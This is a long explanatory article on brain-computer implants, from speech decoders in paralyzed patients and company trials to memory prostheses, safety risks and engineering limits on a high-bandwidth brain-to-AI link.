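The nearest thing to a test of merging humans with machines through implants comes from patients whose brains are already connected to computers. Most are paralyzed and have lost the use of their hands or voice through a spinal cord injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The implant gives them another way to speak or use a computer. Very few people have received one. The 2025 review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found 15 studies of implants with electrodes inside the cortex, covering 29 cases, all with electrodes from one company, Blackrock Neurotech.

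### From electrode to sentence

The best-documented patient is a man with ALS known as T15, who joined the American BrainGate2 trial in 2023 at age 45. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes each step between his brain and the screen.

Surgeons placed four arrays, each with 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, in the strip of T15's cortex that controls the muscles of speech. He can no longer speak intelligibly, but the neurons there still fire when he tries. Wires carry the signals under his scalp to sockets fixed to his skull, where a carer plugs in a cable. A computer samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Every 20 milliseconds, it reduces the samples from each electrode to two numbers, making 512 in all. The first is how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which usually means that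 a nearby neuron has fired. The second is the signal's power at the frequencies typical of neurons firing.

A neural network, the decoder, converts these numbers into speech sounds. Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability to each of the 39 phonemes of American English, to silence, and to a "blank" that means nothing new has happened. Training it is awkward because the researchers know which sentence T15 was trying to say but not when he attempted each sound. They use a method that adds up the probabilities of all possible timings. If x is the recorded activity and y is the sequence of phonemes in the sentence, then

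P(y | x) = Σ_π ∏_t p_t(π_t)

Here p_t(π_t) is the probability the network gives to symbol π_t at step t. The sum covers every string π that becomes y when one merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. For a word made of the phonemes N and OH, the strings "N, N, blank, OH" and "blank, N, OH, OH" both count. Training adjusts the network to maximize this sum for the correct sentence.

A language model then looks for words. It searches a vocabulary of 125,000 for sequences that match the phonemes and are also plausible English. In simplified form, it looks for the sentence W with the highest value of

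log P(phonemes of W | x) + λ log P(W)

where λ sets how much weight the model gives to ordinary English relative to the neural signals. If the decoder can't tell "air" from "hair", the word "conditioning" will settle it. When T15 finishes a sentence, a large language model rescores the best candidates, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read out the result. This correction has a cost, because mistakes also come out as fluent English. T15 rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as only mostly correct.

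Moving a cursor requires less processing. Another network takes in the power at each electrode every 10 milliseconds and outputs a speed and direction, while a separate decoder detects clicks. T15 first imagined his hand on a mouse. Over time he stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by what he called "intuition".

AI has improved decoding and error correction much more than recording. Card and colleagues replaced their recurrent network, which processes a signal step by step, with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The typical wait for a finished sentence fell from 2.7 seconds to 1.8. The decoder also keeps training on T15's confirmed sentences as he talks, so it adapts to slow changes in his signals. A neural network cut the cursor's daily calibration from 17 minutes to 9. But the electrodes are Utah arrays, a design from the 1990s, so much of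 the progress has come from making better guesses from limited recordings. Language models help most with things people commonly say and less with original thoughts.

### Speed and accuracy

Until 2023, the fastest communication implant decoded imagined handwriting. A man with a spinal cord injury imagined writing each letter with a pen, and Willett and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognize the letters. The review *Recent applications of EEG-based brain-computer-interface in the medical field* gives his speed as 90 characters per minute with 94.1 per cent accuracy. Autocorrection raised the accuracy above 99 per cent, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, which puts ordinary typing on a smartphone at 115 characters per minute. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used an implant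 that rests on the surface of the brain and had a participant silently try to say code words for letters (such as "alpha" for *a*). *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022) reports a speed of 29.4 characters per minute with this method.

Decoding whole words is much faster. Willett's group reached 62 words per minute in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023). In the same year, Metzger and colleagues at UCSF reached 78 words per minute in a woman who had had a stroke, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Both systems got about one word in four wrong. T15's first results, in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), were slower but far more accurate.

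| Trial | Electrodes | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2021 | 192 | 90 characters (18 words) per minute | 5.9% of characters |
| Silent spelling, 2022 | 128 | 29 characters (6 words) per minute | 6.1% of characters |
| Speech, Willett, 2023 | 256 | 62 words per minute | 23.8% of words |
| Speech, Metzger, 2023 | 253 | 78 words per minute | 25% of words |
| Speech, T15, 2024 | 256 | about 32 words per minute | 2.5% of words |
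| Speech, T15, 2026, aloud | 256 | 31 words per minute | under 1% of words |
| Speech, T15, 2026, silent | 256 | 50 words per minute | 3.5% of words |

Each row describes one person. The speech trials used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, except for Metzger's, which used about a thousand. The smaller vocabulary makes decoding easier.

The last two rows need care because the abstract of the 2026 paper gives an average of 56 words per minute and an accuracy above 99 per cent, which come from different conditions. T15 exceeded 99 per cent when he read prompted sentences aloud at about 31 words per minute. He averaged 56 words per minute in his own conversations, mostly by mouthing the words silently, which he found less tiring. In those conversations the system got 53 per cent of sentences completely right, and he corrected another 13 per cent himself. He marked 26 per cent as mostly correct,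 by which he meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right.

T15 nevertheless used the system for more than 3,800 hours at home without researchers present, and produced nearly two million words. Once his carers could set it up themselves, he used it on 364 of 397 days, and he kept a full-time job. The implant made him about eight times faster than his alternatives, which were an interpreter who could follow his speech (6.8 words per minute) and a mouse that he moved with his head (6.3).

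The best implant lets T15, who is paralyzed, write about as fast as an average typist, so a healthy person would gain no speed from it. Dhakal and colleagues (2018) recorded 168,000 volunteers typing on ordinary keyboards and found an average of 52 words per minute. Conversation runs at about 160 words per minute, nearly three times T15's rate.

Even for a paralyzed person, an implant does not always beat simpler equipment. Researchers measure cursor control by having people select squares on a grid, and calculate

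bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong selections) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 196 small squares, T15 achieved 2.9 bits per second with the implant, equal to a correct selection every 2.6 seconds. With a camera that followed his eyes he managed only 0.8. But on a grid of 36 larger squares the camera won, at 2.6 bits per second against 1.7. T15 went on using his eyes for the large buttons in the system's menus, and kept the implant for his computer's mouse.

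### Voice, inner speech and gesture

A system that waits for the end of a sentence before speaking makes conversation stilted. For the woman from Metzger's trial, Littlejohn and colleagues (2025) produced synthetic speech in 80-millisecond steps while she was still attempting each sentence. She reached about 47 words per minute with a vocabulary of around a thousand words.

Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) turned T15's brain activity directly into sound, with no dictionary in between. He could stress a word, ask a question by raising his pitch, and sing simple melodies. Listeners who wrote down what they heard got a little over half of the words right, compared with about 4 per cent for his unaided speech. This shows how much the other systems rely on their language models. Without one, the user can say anything, including made-up words, but much of it is hard to understand.

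All these systems decode attempts to move. Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested whether an implant in the same region could also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves without trying to move. In four participants, imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted words but weaker. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got 74 per cent of words right in the best case and fewer than half in the worst. The researchers could also detect some numbers that participants were counting silently without being asked to say anything. To prevent such leaks, they trained the system to stay off until the user imagined a password, which it recognized more than 98 per cent of the time.

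These results are the closest any trial has come to reading thoughts, and the thoughts were already in words. A phoneme decoder may get nothing usable from someone who pictures a face or has a vague sense that an argument is wrong.

The 2026 avatar from UCSF adds body language. Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, recorded from three people with electrodes on the surface of the brain, and two of them used the decoded signals to control a full-body figure on a screen. One chose among ten phrases and ten gestures, such as waving or shrugging, which allowed 100 combinations. The other had five phrases and four gestures. Kiến Thức's *Chip não giúp người liệt giao tiếp* reports that in a conversation test, one user averaged 85 per cent for gestures and 75 per cent for speech, while the other had a median of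 100 per cent for both. With so few options, these scores are weak evidence of how well the system would handle free conversation. Brosler told Infobae's *Cómo funciona el implante cerebral* (2026) that the team deliberately kept the set small because they were not sure one implant could separate the two kinds of signal.

Decoders trained on speech alone or gestures alone did worse when participants attempted both together. Some patches of cortex take part in both, and their activity during combined attempts is not simply the sum of the two separate patterns. Training on a mixture of separate and combined attempts largely solved the problem. But healthy people who wanted a brain-computer interface as an extra channel would have to use it while the same tissue was also controlling their speech and movement, so they would face this interference all day.

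### The companies and the Chinese programmes

Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, expects humans and machines to become one, Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge*. The company's trials have more modest aims. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements, reports 21 participants by late January 2026, with trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. A robot inserts flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes, and the device is wireless. Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second and that several participants have reached this range. One exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements assigned to letters. Because Neuralink chose which results to publish, they show what its best users can do, but the typical user's performance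 is unclear. No regulator has approved the device for sale.

Synchron's Stentrode can be implanted without opening the skull. A doctor threads the mesh tube through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that in the COMMAND trial, placing the device took a median of 20 minutes, and none of the six participants had a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels during the year. They could use it to point and click. Because the implant sits in a blood vessel, it is farther from the neurons than an electrode inside the cortex, so its signal is poorer and it cannot pick out single cells.

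Ten people in the United States and Australia received the first version of the Stentrode, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which relays a *Wired* investigation. Synchron began testing a wireless second version in 2026 and then paused the trial because the lead that carries signals from the implant to its electronics did not perform as expected. The company says the fault posed no danger and that it made the decision without an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

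Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant could hold conversations in her own words. Surgeons in Michigan had implanted its wireless Connexus device in June in the 68-year-old woman, who has a motor neuron disease. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak* reports that the device has more than 400 electrodes and also worked when she only imagined speaking. By October, Paradromics says, she was sending texts and making phone calls independently. The company plans to enrol ten people. It gave no speed or error rate in either announcement, so nobody can yet say whether its additional electrodes give better results than T15's 256.

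Chinese groups have had to adapt the decoder to Mandarin, which has only a few hundred syllables, though each can carry several tones that change its meaning. Qian and colleagues (2025) decoded 394 syllables from one participant with 256 surface electrodes, and identified a median of 71 per cent of them correctly when the participant read single characters. At Zhejiang University, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Handwriting Trajectories from Intracortical Brain Signals for Brain‐to‐Text Communication*, reconstructed complex characters that a paralyzed person was trying to write. Their method allows for imagined strokes whose shape and timing can differ from what the researchers assumed. Unlike Neuralink's implant, NEO, from Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle, has just eight electrodes, which lie on the membrane around the brain. People with spinal cord injuries use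 it to close an air-powered glove around their paralyzed hand.

### Sending information into the brain

Merging humans with machines requires information to pass both into and out of the brain, but speech implants only send it out. Participant T15, for example, receives the output through his ordinary senses, by reading his words on a screen and hearing them aloud.

The most successful device for sending information into the nervous system is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received. A processor behind the ear splits sound into frequency bands, and up to about two dozen electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve at places that correspond to those frequencies. Many users can follow speech on the telephone. So few electrodes are enough because the inner ear is arranged by pitch and the brain learns, over months, to interpret the crude signal. Music and noisy rooms remain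 difficult. The implant does not stimulate the cortex directly, and it carries less information than a healthy ear.

Restoring touch requires stimulating the brain itself. Flesher and colleagues (2021) worked with a man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When sensors in the robot's hand touched something, other electrodes stimulated the area of his cortex that had once received sensations from his own hand. His median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds with the stimulation off to 10.2 seconds with it on. This is good evidence, though from only one person, that a signal sent into the cortex can be useful.

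Artificial vision works best when most of the visual system is intact. Holz and colleagues (2025) implanted 378-pixel chips under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. After a year, vision had improved meaningfully in 26 of the 32 people they could assess, and many could read letters and words using glasses that could magnify the image. When the eye or optic nerve no longer works, an implant has to send its signal to the visual cortex. Fernández and colleagues (2021) implanted 96 electrodes there in a blind woman for six months, and she learned to recognize some letters and simple shapes made of points of light.

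These devices supply sensations, which the person's brain has to interpret in the usual way. None of them transmits a fact, a sentence or a skill. Kurzweil's cloud neocortex would have to exchange abstract thoughts with the brain, and researchers do not know how the brain encodes them.

### Memory prostheses

The memory prosthesis comes closer to altering thought. It grew out of work by Theodore Berger's group, whose chips Kurzweil cited as an early case of gradual replacement. Hampson and colleagues (2018) tested it in epilepsy patients whose doctors, looking for the source of their seizures, had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories.

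Each patient saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. During the task, the researchers recorded from two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. They built a mathematical model that predicted the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3 on trials where the patient later remembered the image. Then they stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at new images. Compared with trials in the same patients without this stimulation, memory improved by 37 per cent over the short delay in the task, and by about 35 per cent when the patients had to recognize the images later.

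Later work makes the effect look less dependable. Roeder and colleagues (2024) simplified the method by using one fixed stimulation pattern for each category of image, such as animals or buildings. In 14 patients, the stimulation made a significant difference in only about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category tested, and improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, it made a significant difference in about 38 per cent of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

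Other groups stimulate the brain without trying to write a specific code. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) monitored the brain activity of 25 epilepsy patients as they studied lists of words, and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only when the activity suggested that a patient was failing to memorise a word. Recall rose by about 15 per cent. Timing and place seem to matter a great deal. When Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal region in 49 patients without adjusting the stimulation to their brain activity, memory got worse.

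No published trial has shown that an implant can give a healthy person a 35 per cent gain in memory. All of these patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and the researchers compared them with themselves rather than with healthy people. If the benefit is largest in those with the poorest memory, as Roeder's results suggest, the device may mainly repair impaired memory.

No other implant trial has raised a healthy person's thinking ability above normal. The trials enrol sick or disabled people, since few ethics committees would allow brain surgery on a healthy person for an uncertain gain. The closest to a superhuman result is a Neuralink participant's cursor speed, which passed the average for able-bodied people using a mouse, though pointing faster does not mean he thinks better.

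### What can go wrong

Brain surgery can cause bleeding, infection and seizures. The best long-term safety figures come from BrainGate. Rubin and colleagues (2023) followed 14 participants for a total of more than 12,000 days and counted 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. The most common was irritated skin around the socket on the head. No participant had an infection inside the skull or needed the device removed for safety reasons. These risks are low enough to make the implant attractive to someone who cannot speak.

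The companies have tested their implants in too few patients to rule out serious harm. None of the six patients in Synchron's trial had a serious event, but the 95 per cent upper limit on the true risk is still 39 per cent. Neuralink also claims no serious device-related events, and for its 21 participants the same calculation gives a limit of 13 per cent. A risk of one in a hundred would be tolerable for many paralyzed people but unacceptable in a product for millions of healthy people. Ruling it out with the same confidence would take about 300 patients without an event.

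Implants can also stop working. In 2024 several of the implant's threads slipped out of the brain of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, within weeks of surgery, and he lost control of the cursor until engineers changed the decoding software. The website Live in the Future, relying on press reports, puts the loss at about 870 of 1,024 electrodes. Neuralink says it has since changed its methods and that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. Arbaugh regained control with perhaps 150 electrodes, which is further evidence that software can compensate for much of the lost signal.

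Signals do not always decay quickly, even around rigid electrodes. After 19 months, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each of T15's arrays could still detect spikes, and the pattern of activity when he spoke had changed only moderately. Signals from implants on the surface of the brain may be more stable. The spelling participant's signals were stable more than 128 weeks after surgery, and Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, report that a man with ALS used the same decoder for three months without recalibration. A healthy thirty-year-old would want an implant to last for decades, much longer than any of these periods.

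A patient can also lose a working device because the company that makes it fails. More than 350 blind people had received the Argus II retinal implant when its maker, Second Sight, stopped supporting it. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that users were left with hardware in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade.

Rita Leggett was one of 15 Australians with epilepsy who tested an implant made by the company NeuroVista. The device only warned of coming seizures, which let her take medicine in time, but she came to feel that she and the device had become one. When the company ran out of money, she and her husband offered to buy the implant, without success, and surgeons removed it against her wishes. Years later, she still grieved for it as a lost part of herself. *How I Became Myself After Merging With a Computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with her.

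## Engineering estimates for a high-capacity link between brain and computer

Elon Musk argues that people need a faster connection to computers to keep up with AI. They take in a great deal through their eyes and ears, but can communicate with a machine only through their fingers or voice. He calls this "a bandwidth problem", and has said that Neuralink's purpose is to create an interface fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI". Kurzweil now says much the same. At an event in September 2026, he described devices like the smartphone as a barrier that slows people's access to AI, and said he wanted to merge the phone with the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

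The argument for a high-capacity link works only if thought is much faster than typing or talking. Zheng and Meister (2024) conclude in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that it is not, and estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second.

### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits can therefore identify one possibility out of 2^10, or about a thousand. To find someone's information rate, Zheng and Meister ask how many different outcomes that person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variation that doesn't affect the task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the extra force isn't counted.

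An expert typist copies about 120 words per minute, or two per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, much less than the number of keys on the keyboard would suggest. That gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

The typist's fingers might limit the typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements. Tommy Cherry, who set a world record in 2023, studied his for 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65/5.5, or 11.8, bits per second. Blindfolded solvers tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be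 surprising if the hands were much slower than the mind.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |
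| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

These figures support a rate on the order of ten bits per second, but not a precise value of ten. The highest is ten times the lowest, and the rate for speaking is three times the rate for listening, probably because the underlying studies allowed for different amounts of predictability in language. All of them are far below the rate at which the senses take in information. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister say the ratio of the information the senses take in to the information people use, roughly 100 million to one, may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

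In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead of an implant. They call the belief that the link would be faster "the Musk illusion". People could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel able to have all of them at once, but they have them one at a time. Zheng and Meister are nearly as sceptical about implants for patients. A computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person, and most paralyzed people can speak, so they could direct an exoskeleton by voice without brain surgery.

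By the same count, the average typist's 52 words per minute is a little over 4 bits per second. A perfect interface running at 50 bits per second, the highest rate in the table, would be about twelve times faster than typing, but a healthy person can already triple their typing rate by talking. The interface would bring a one-time improvement, whereas the world's AI computing grows twelvefold in less than three years if it doubles every nine months.

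### What the critics dispute

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he thought the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. People would want a link to AI mainly for those tasks, so the omission matters little here.

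In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle estimates the information in body posture. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, recording them ten times a second takes 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This is an upper limit, because joints don't move independently and most postures follow predictably from the last. Angle accepts that deliberate choices are slow. His company, Paradromics, has a commercial interest in showing that implants still need many electrodes, but he is right that an implant may have to collect a great deal of neural data to recover a few bits of intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate.

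He also thinks task performance is the wrong measure of what people want from an interface. Suppose a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralyzed player could send that decision to a robot through a very simple implant, but would miss the experience of throwing the ball. This is a good reason to build better prostheses, but it does not support Musk's argument, which is about keeping pace with machine intelligence.

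Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks, so they cannot exclude a faster stream of thought that never reaches behaviour. Jiang doubts that such a stream runs orders of magnitude faster, because the brain evolved to control a body at the body's pace. The rhythms of mammalian brains have changed little even though brain volume has grown several thousandfold.

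Bits per second also don't measure how much a message achieves. As Jiang points out, a short sentence can convey a lot when speaker and listener share a language and a history. The head of a large company can get a lot done with a few sentences because the staff know how to act on them. An AI that knows its user well could likewise do a lot with an ordinary typed request. If people fall behind machines, low bandwidth may therefore not be the reason.

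Kurzweil's plan largely avoids the ten-bit limit, because his virtual neurons would help form thoughts rather than receive finished ones. The brain carries much more information internally than it puts out. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. But a machine that helped form thoughts would have to exchange signals with a very large number of neurons. And if the person still made only ten bits' worth of choices each second, most of the additional thinking would happen without their choosing it.

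### How long it would take to reach every neuron

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. They surveyed 56 studies, and the best fit was 7.4 years, according to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. At that rate, they expected researchers to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. The forecast was good, as researchers now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons in animals with Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon needles with thousands of recording sites.

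Growth in the number of neurons recorded at once may have sped up. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson later repeated the analysis with different models and got doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years. Microscopes can record more cells than electrodes by scanning neurons that glow when they are active. *Synthetic Data Resource and Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms* puts the best recordings at about 1,000 neurons with Neuropixels electrodes and 10,000 with fast imaging.

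A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Going from 1,000 neurons to 86 billion takes 26.4 doublings (log₂(8.6 × 10^7)). Starting from 10,000 takes 23.

| Neurons recorded now | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7.4 years | Every 5.6 years | Every 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4 | 195 years | 148 years | 119 years |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 170 years | 129 years | 104 years |

Even the most favourable combination takes until about 2130, roughly a century after Kurzweil's date for connecting the cortex to the cloud. At the fastest of these rates, a count of 1,000 neurons would have grown to about 19,000 by 2045.

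Computing is growing much faster than the number of neurons recorded, which doubles every 4.5 years. In that time, the world's AI computing would grow 64-fold at its recent pace of doubling every nine months. If spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved, doubling every 1.7 years, computing would still grow about sixfold. As long as these trends continue, the link will fall further behind the computer it connects to each year.

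A forecast for 2130 is unreliable, and a new method could break the trend. The calculation may also be too strict, because a useful link may need only a small sample of neurons. The best speech implant works with 256 electrodes. But the calculation starts from the best recordings in animals, which is optimistic. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, a new company in the field, expects the electrode implants that people could plausibly have within five years to offer hundreds or thousands of channels, or tens of thousands at best, with about one neuron per channel. These figures are all for recording, but a machine that takes part in thought also has to send signals back to chosen cells at the right moment.

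### Heat, damage and data

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) examined the physical limits on recording every neuron in a mouse's brain and concluded that every existing method would need to improve by orders of magnitude. Some methods recorded more neurons only by recording more slowly. They noted that light-sheet microscopes could already record about 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, but on a timescale of 1.25 seconds, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second.

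Heat is the hardest limit for electronics inside the head. Engineers try to keep an implant from warming the surrounding tissue by more than a degree or two. If an implant could safely add 2 watts, spread evenly, to the brain's own 20, it could use 2 W / (8.6 × 10^10), or about 23 trillionths of a watt, for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The amplifier for one electrode typically uses a millionth of a watt or more, over 40,000 times that amount, and the implant needs additional power to process and transmit the signals.

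Tissue damage depends more on what the electrodes cut through than on how much space they take up. An electrode can usually distinguish individual neurons up to about 0.1 millimetres away. A grid of needles 0.02 millimetres wide and 0.2 millimetres apart would pass close to nearly every neuron and displace only 1 per cent of the brain. But covering a human brain would take several hundred thousand needles. Capillaries lie much closer together than the needles, so each needle would tear many as it went in. Scar tissue then forms around electrodes and gradually weakens their signals.

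The implant also has to send its data out of the skull. An implant that samples each electrode 30,000 times a second, as T15's does, and uses ten bits per sample produces 300,000 bits per second per electrode. For 1,024 electrodes that is about 300 megabits per second, roughly what a good home internet connection carries. With one electrode for every neuron in the brain, the total would be 2.6 × 10^16 bits per second. The implant can avoid sending most of this by reporting only the spikes. If each neuron fires once a second, recording the millisecond in which it fired takes about 10 bits, so the total for the brain falls to about 860 gigabits per second. But finding the spikes takes computation inside the skull, which produces heat. Sending data by radio uses more power as the data rate rises, a trade-off that Marblestone and colleagues judged severe. They thought infrared light or ultrasound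 might do better, because many separate beams can work side by side.

### Why a recording is not a thought

Recordings of a neuron's spikes do not come with labels for what the spikes represent. Researchers trained T15's decoder on known sentences, but nobody has comparable labels for a vague plan or a half-formed doubt.

Recording more neurons brings only modest gains in predictive accuracy. Stevenson and Kording tested how well different models predict when a neuron will fire. Adding more cells makes no difference to a model that explains each cell separately by what the animal sees or does. Accuracy does rise if the model includes the cells' influence on one another, but only with the logarithm of their number, so each doubling adds about the same small amount. They expect even this gain to level off once a recording includes most of a cell's inputs. If the number of recorded neurons grew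 exponentially, predictions would therefore improve only linearly. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected new tools to move the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it.

Paradromics reports that its implant reached more than 200 bits per second in sheep, 10 to 20 times what people have achieved in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials. Researchers played the sheep sequences of five tones, each standing for a letter, and a computer worked out the letters from the animals' brain activity. This is good evidence that the hardware can pick up detailed signals. But the sheep were hearing the tones without knowing that they stood for letters, so the result provides little evidence about how fast an animal or a person could express an intention.

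Jiang adds that even a correctly decoded signal may not be something the person wants to say. Several words may become active before someone chooses one, and a person may prepare a movement and then cancel it. A system with access to all this activity could predict a good deal about its user, but the user has to select or approve the result before the system can speak for them. That approval takes time, so as implants improve, the user's own pace eventually limits the speed of communication.

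Writing a skill into the brain is harder still. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's cortical activity into a beginner. The pattern would have to suit the beginner's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, but the pianist developed it through years of practice with a different body. Stimulation might speed up the beginner's practice. Jiang leaves open whether anyone could write facts and concepts directly into the brain, which Kurzweil's version would need most.

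### Nanobots

Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid surgery by travelling through the blood. Capillaries pass within a few hundredths of a millimetre of nearly every neuron, a reach that needles cannot match. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) develops a version of the idea, and its listed affiliations include Kurzweil Technologies. The robots it describes would leave the capillaries, cross the blood-brain barrier (the tightly sealed vessel walls that keep most substances out of the brain), station themselves at neurons, synapses and glia, and relay what they detect to computers in the cloud.

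Space would not be an obstacle. Even if each robot were as large as a red blood cell, about 90 cubic micrometres, 86 billion of them would fill only about 8 cubic centimetres. But together they would have the same heat budget as any other implant, which would leave each robot 23 trillionths of a watt for sensing, moving and communicating.

Nobody has tested the proposal in animals, because nobody has built the robots. Engineers would first have to make machines of this complexity by the billion. They would then have to show that the robots can steer, cross the blood-brain barrier without damaging it, find the right cells and draw power for years without clogging blood vessels or provoking the immune system. They would also need a way to remove the robots from anyone who wanted to stop using them.

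### Subsense

Subsense, the Californian company that Kurzweil joined in 2026 as a product and vision adviser, has a less ambitious plan that doesn't require building robots. Users would inhale passive nanoparticles from something like an allergy spray. The particles would travel from the nose into the brain, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use them to read or stimulate neurons. The Rundown's *Ray Kurzweil joins Subsense's push for a brain interface* describes two kinds of particle. One would reveal the activity of nearby neurons by changing how it scatters near-infrared light when the electric field around it changes, and the other would stimulate neurons.

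The company has raised $27 million and has done some experiments on mice, but Oreskovic reports no measurements from them, and the cap at the September event was a non-working mock-up. According to BioPharma BoardRoom's *Subsense Expands Funding to $27M Following Early Breakthroughs in Nanoparticle BCI Development*, the latest investment will pay for work on sensing, safety in living animals and smaller hardware, all of which the idea depends on. A separate group is working on related particles that respond to magnetic fields. Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues (2026) present the physics behind them and a projected route to a working technology in *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle-Based Wireless Brain-Computer Interface*.

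Subsense still has to show that enough particles reach the intended part of the brain, and stay there, without harming it. Mice are a poor guide, especially to the reading step. A mouse has a thin skull and a brain about a centimetre long, whereas a human scalp and skull scatter near-infrared light so strongly that a detector outside the head receives a blurred signal from a great many cells. The company is aiming for clinical pilots between 2027 and 2029, which would be a first test in patients and still far from a consumer product that exchanges thoughts with an AI.

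### Merge Labs

Merge Labs has much more money and a different physical approach. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that the company, co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, raised $252 million in January 2026. Its scientists want to read the brain with ultrasound. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, whereas current electrodes go only a few millimetres, and it can resolve details of about 100 micrometres. Proteins inside the neurons would make their activity visible to ultrasound.

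The ultrasound half of the plan has the best support of any of these methods. In 2021 Norman, Mikhail Shapiro and their colleagues used ultrasound to predict which way two monkeys were about to move their eyes or a hand. Shapiro is a Caltech professor who also co-founded the company and co-wrote the 2013 paper on physical limits. But the team placed the device over an opening in the skull and measured changes in blood flow, which follow the activity of neurons by a second or more. The resolution is also coarser than it sounds, because a cube 100 micrometres on each side contains about 70 neurons at the brain's average density.

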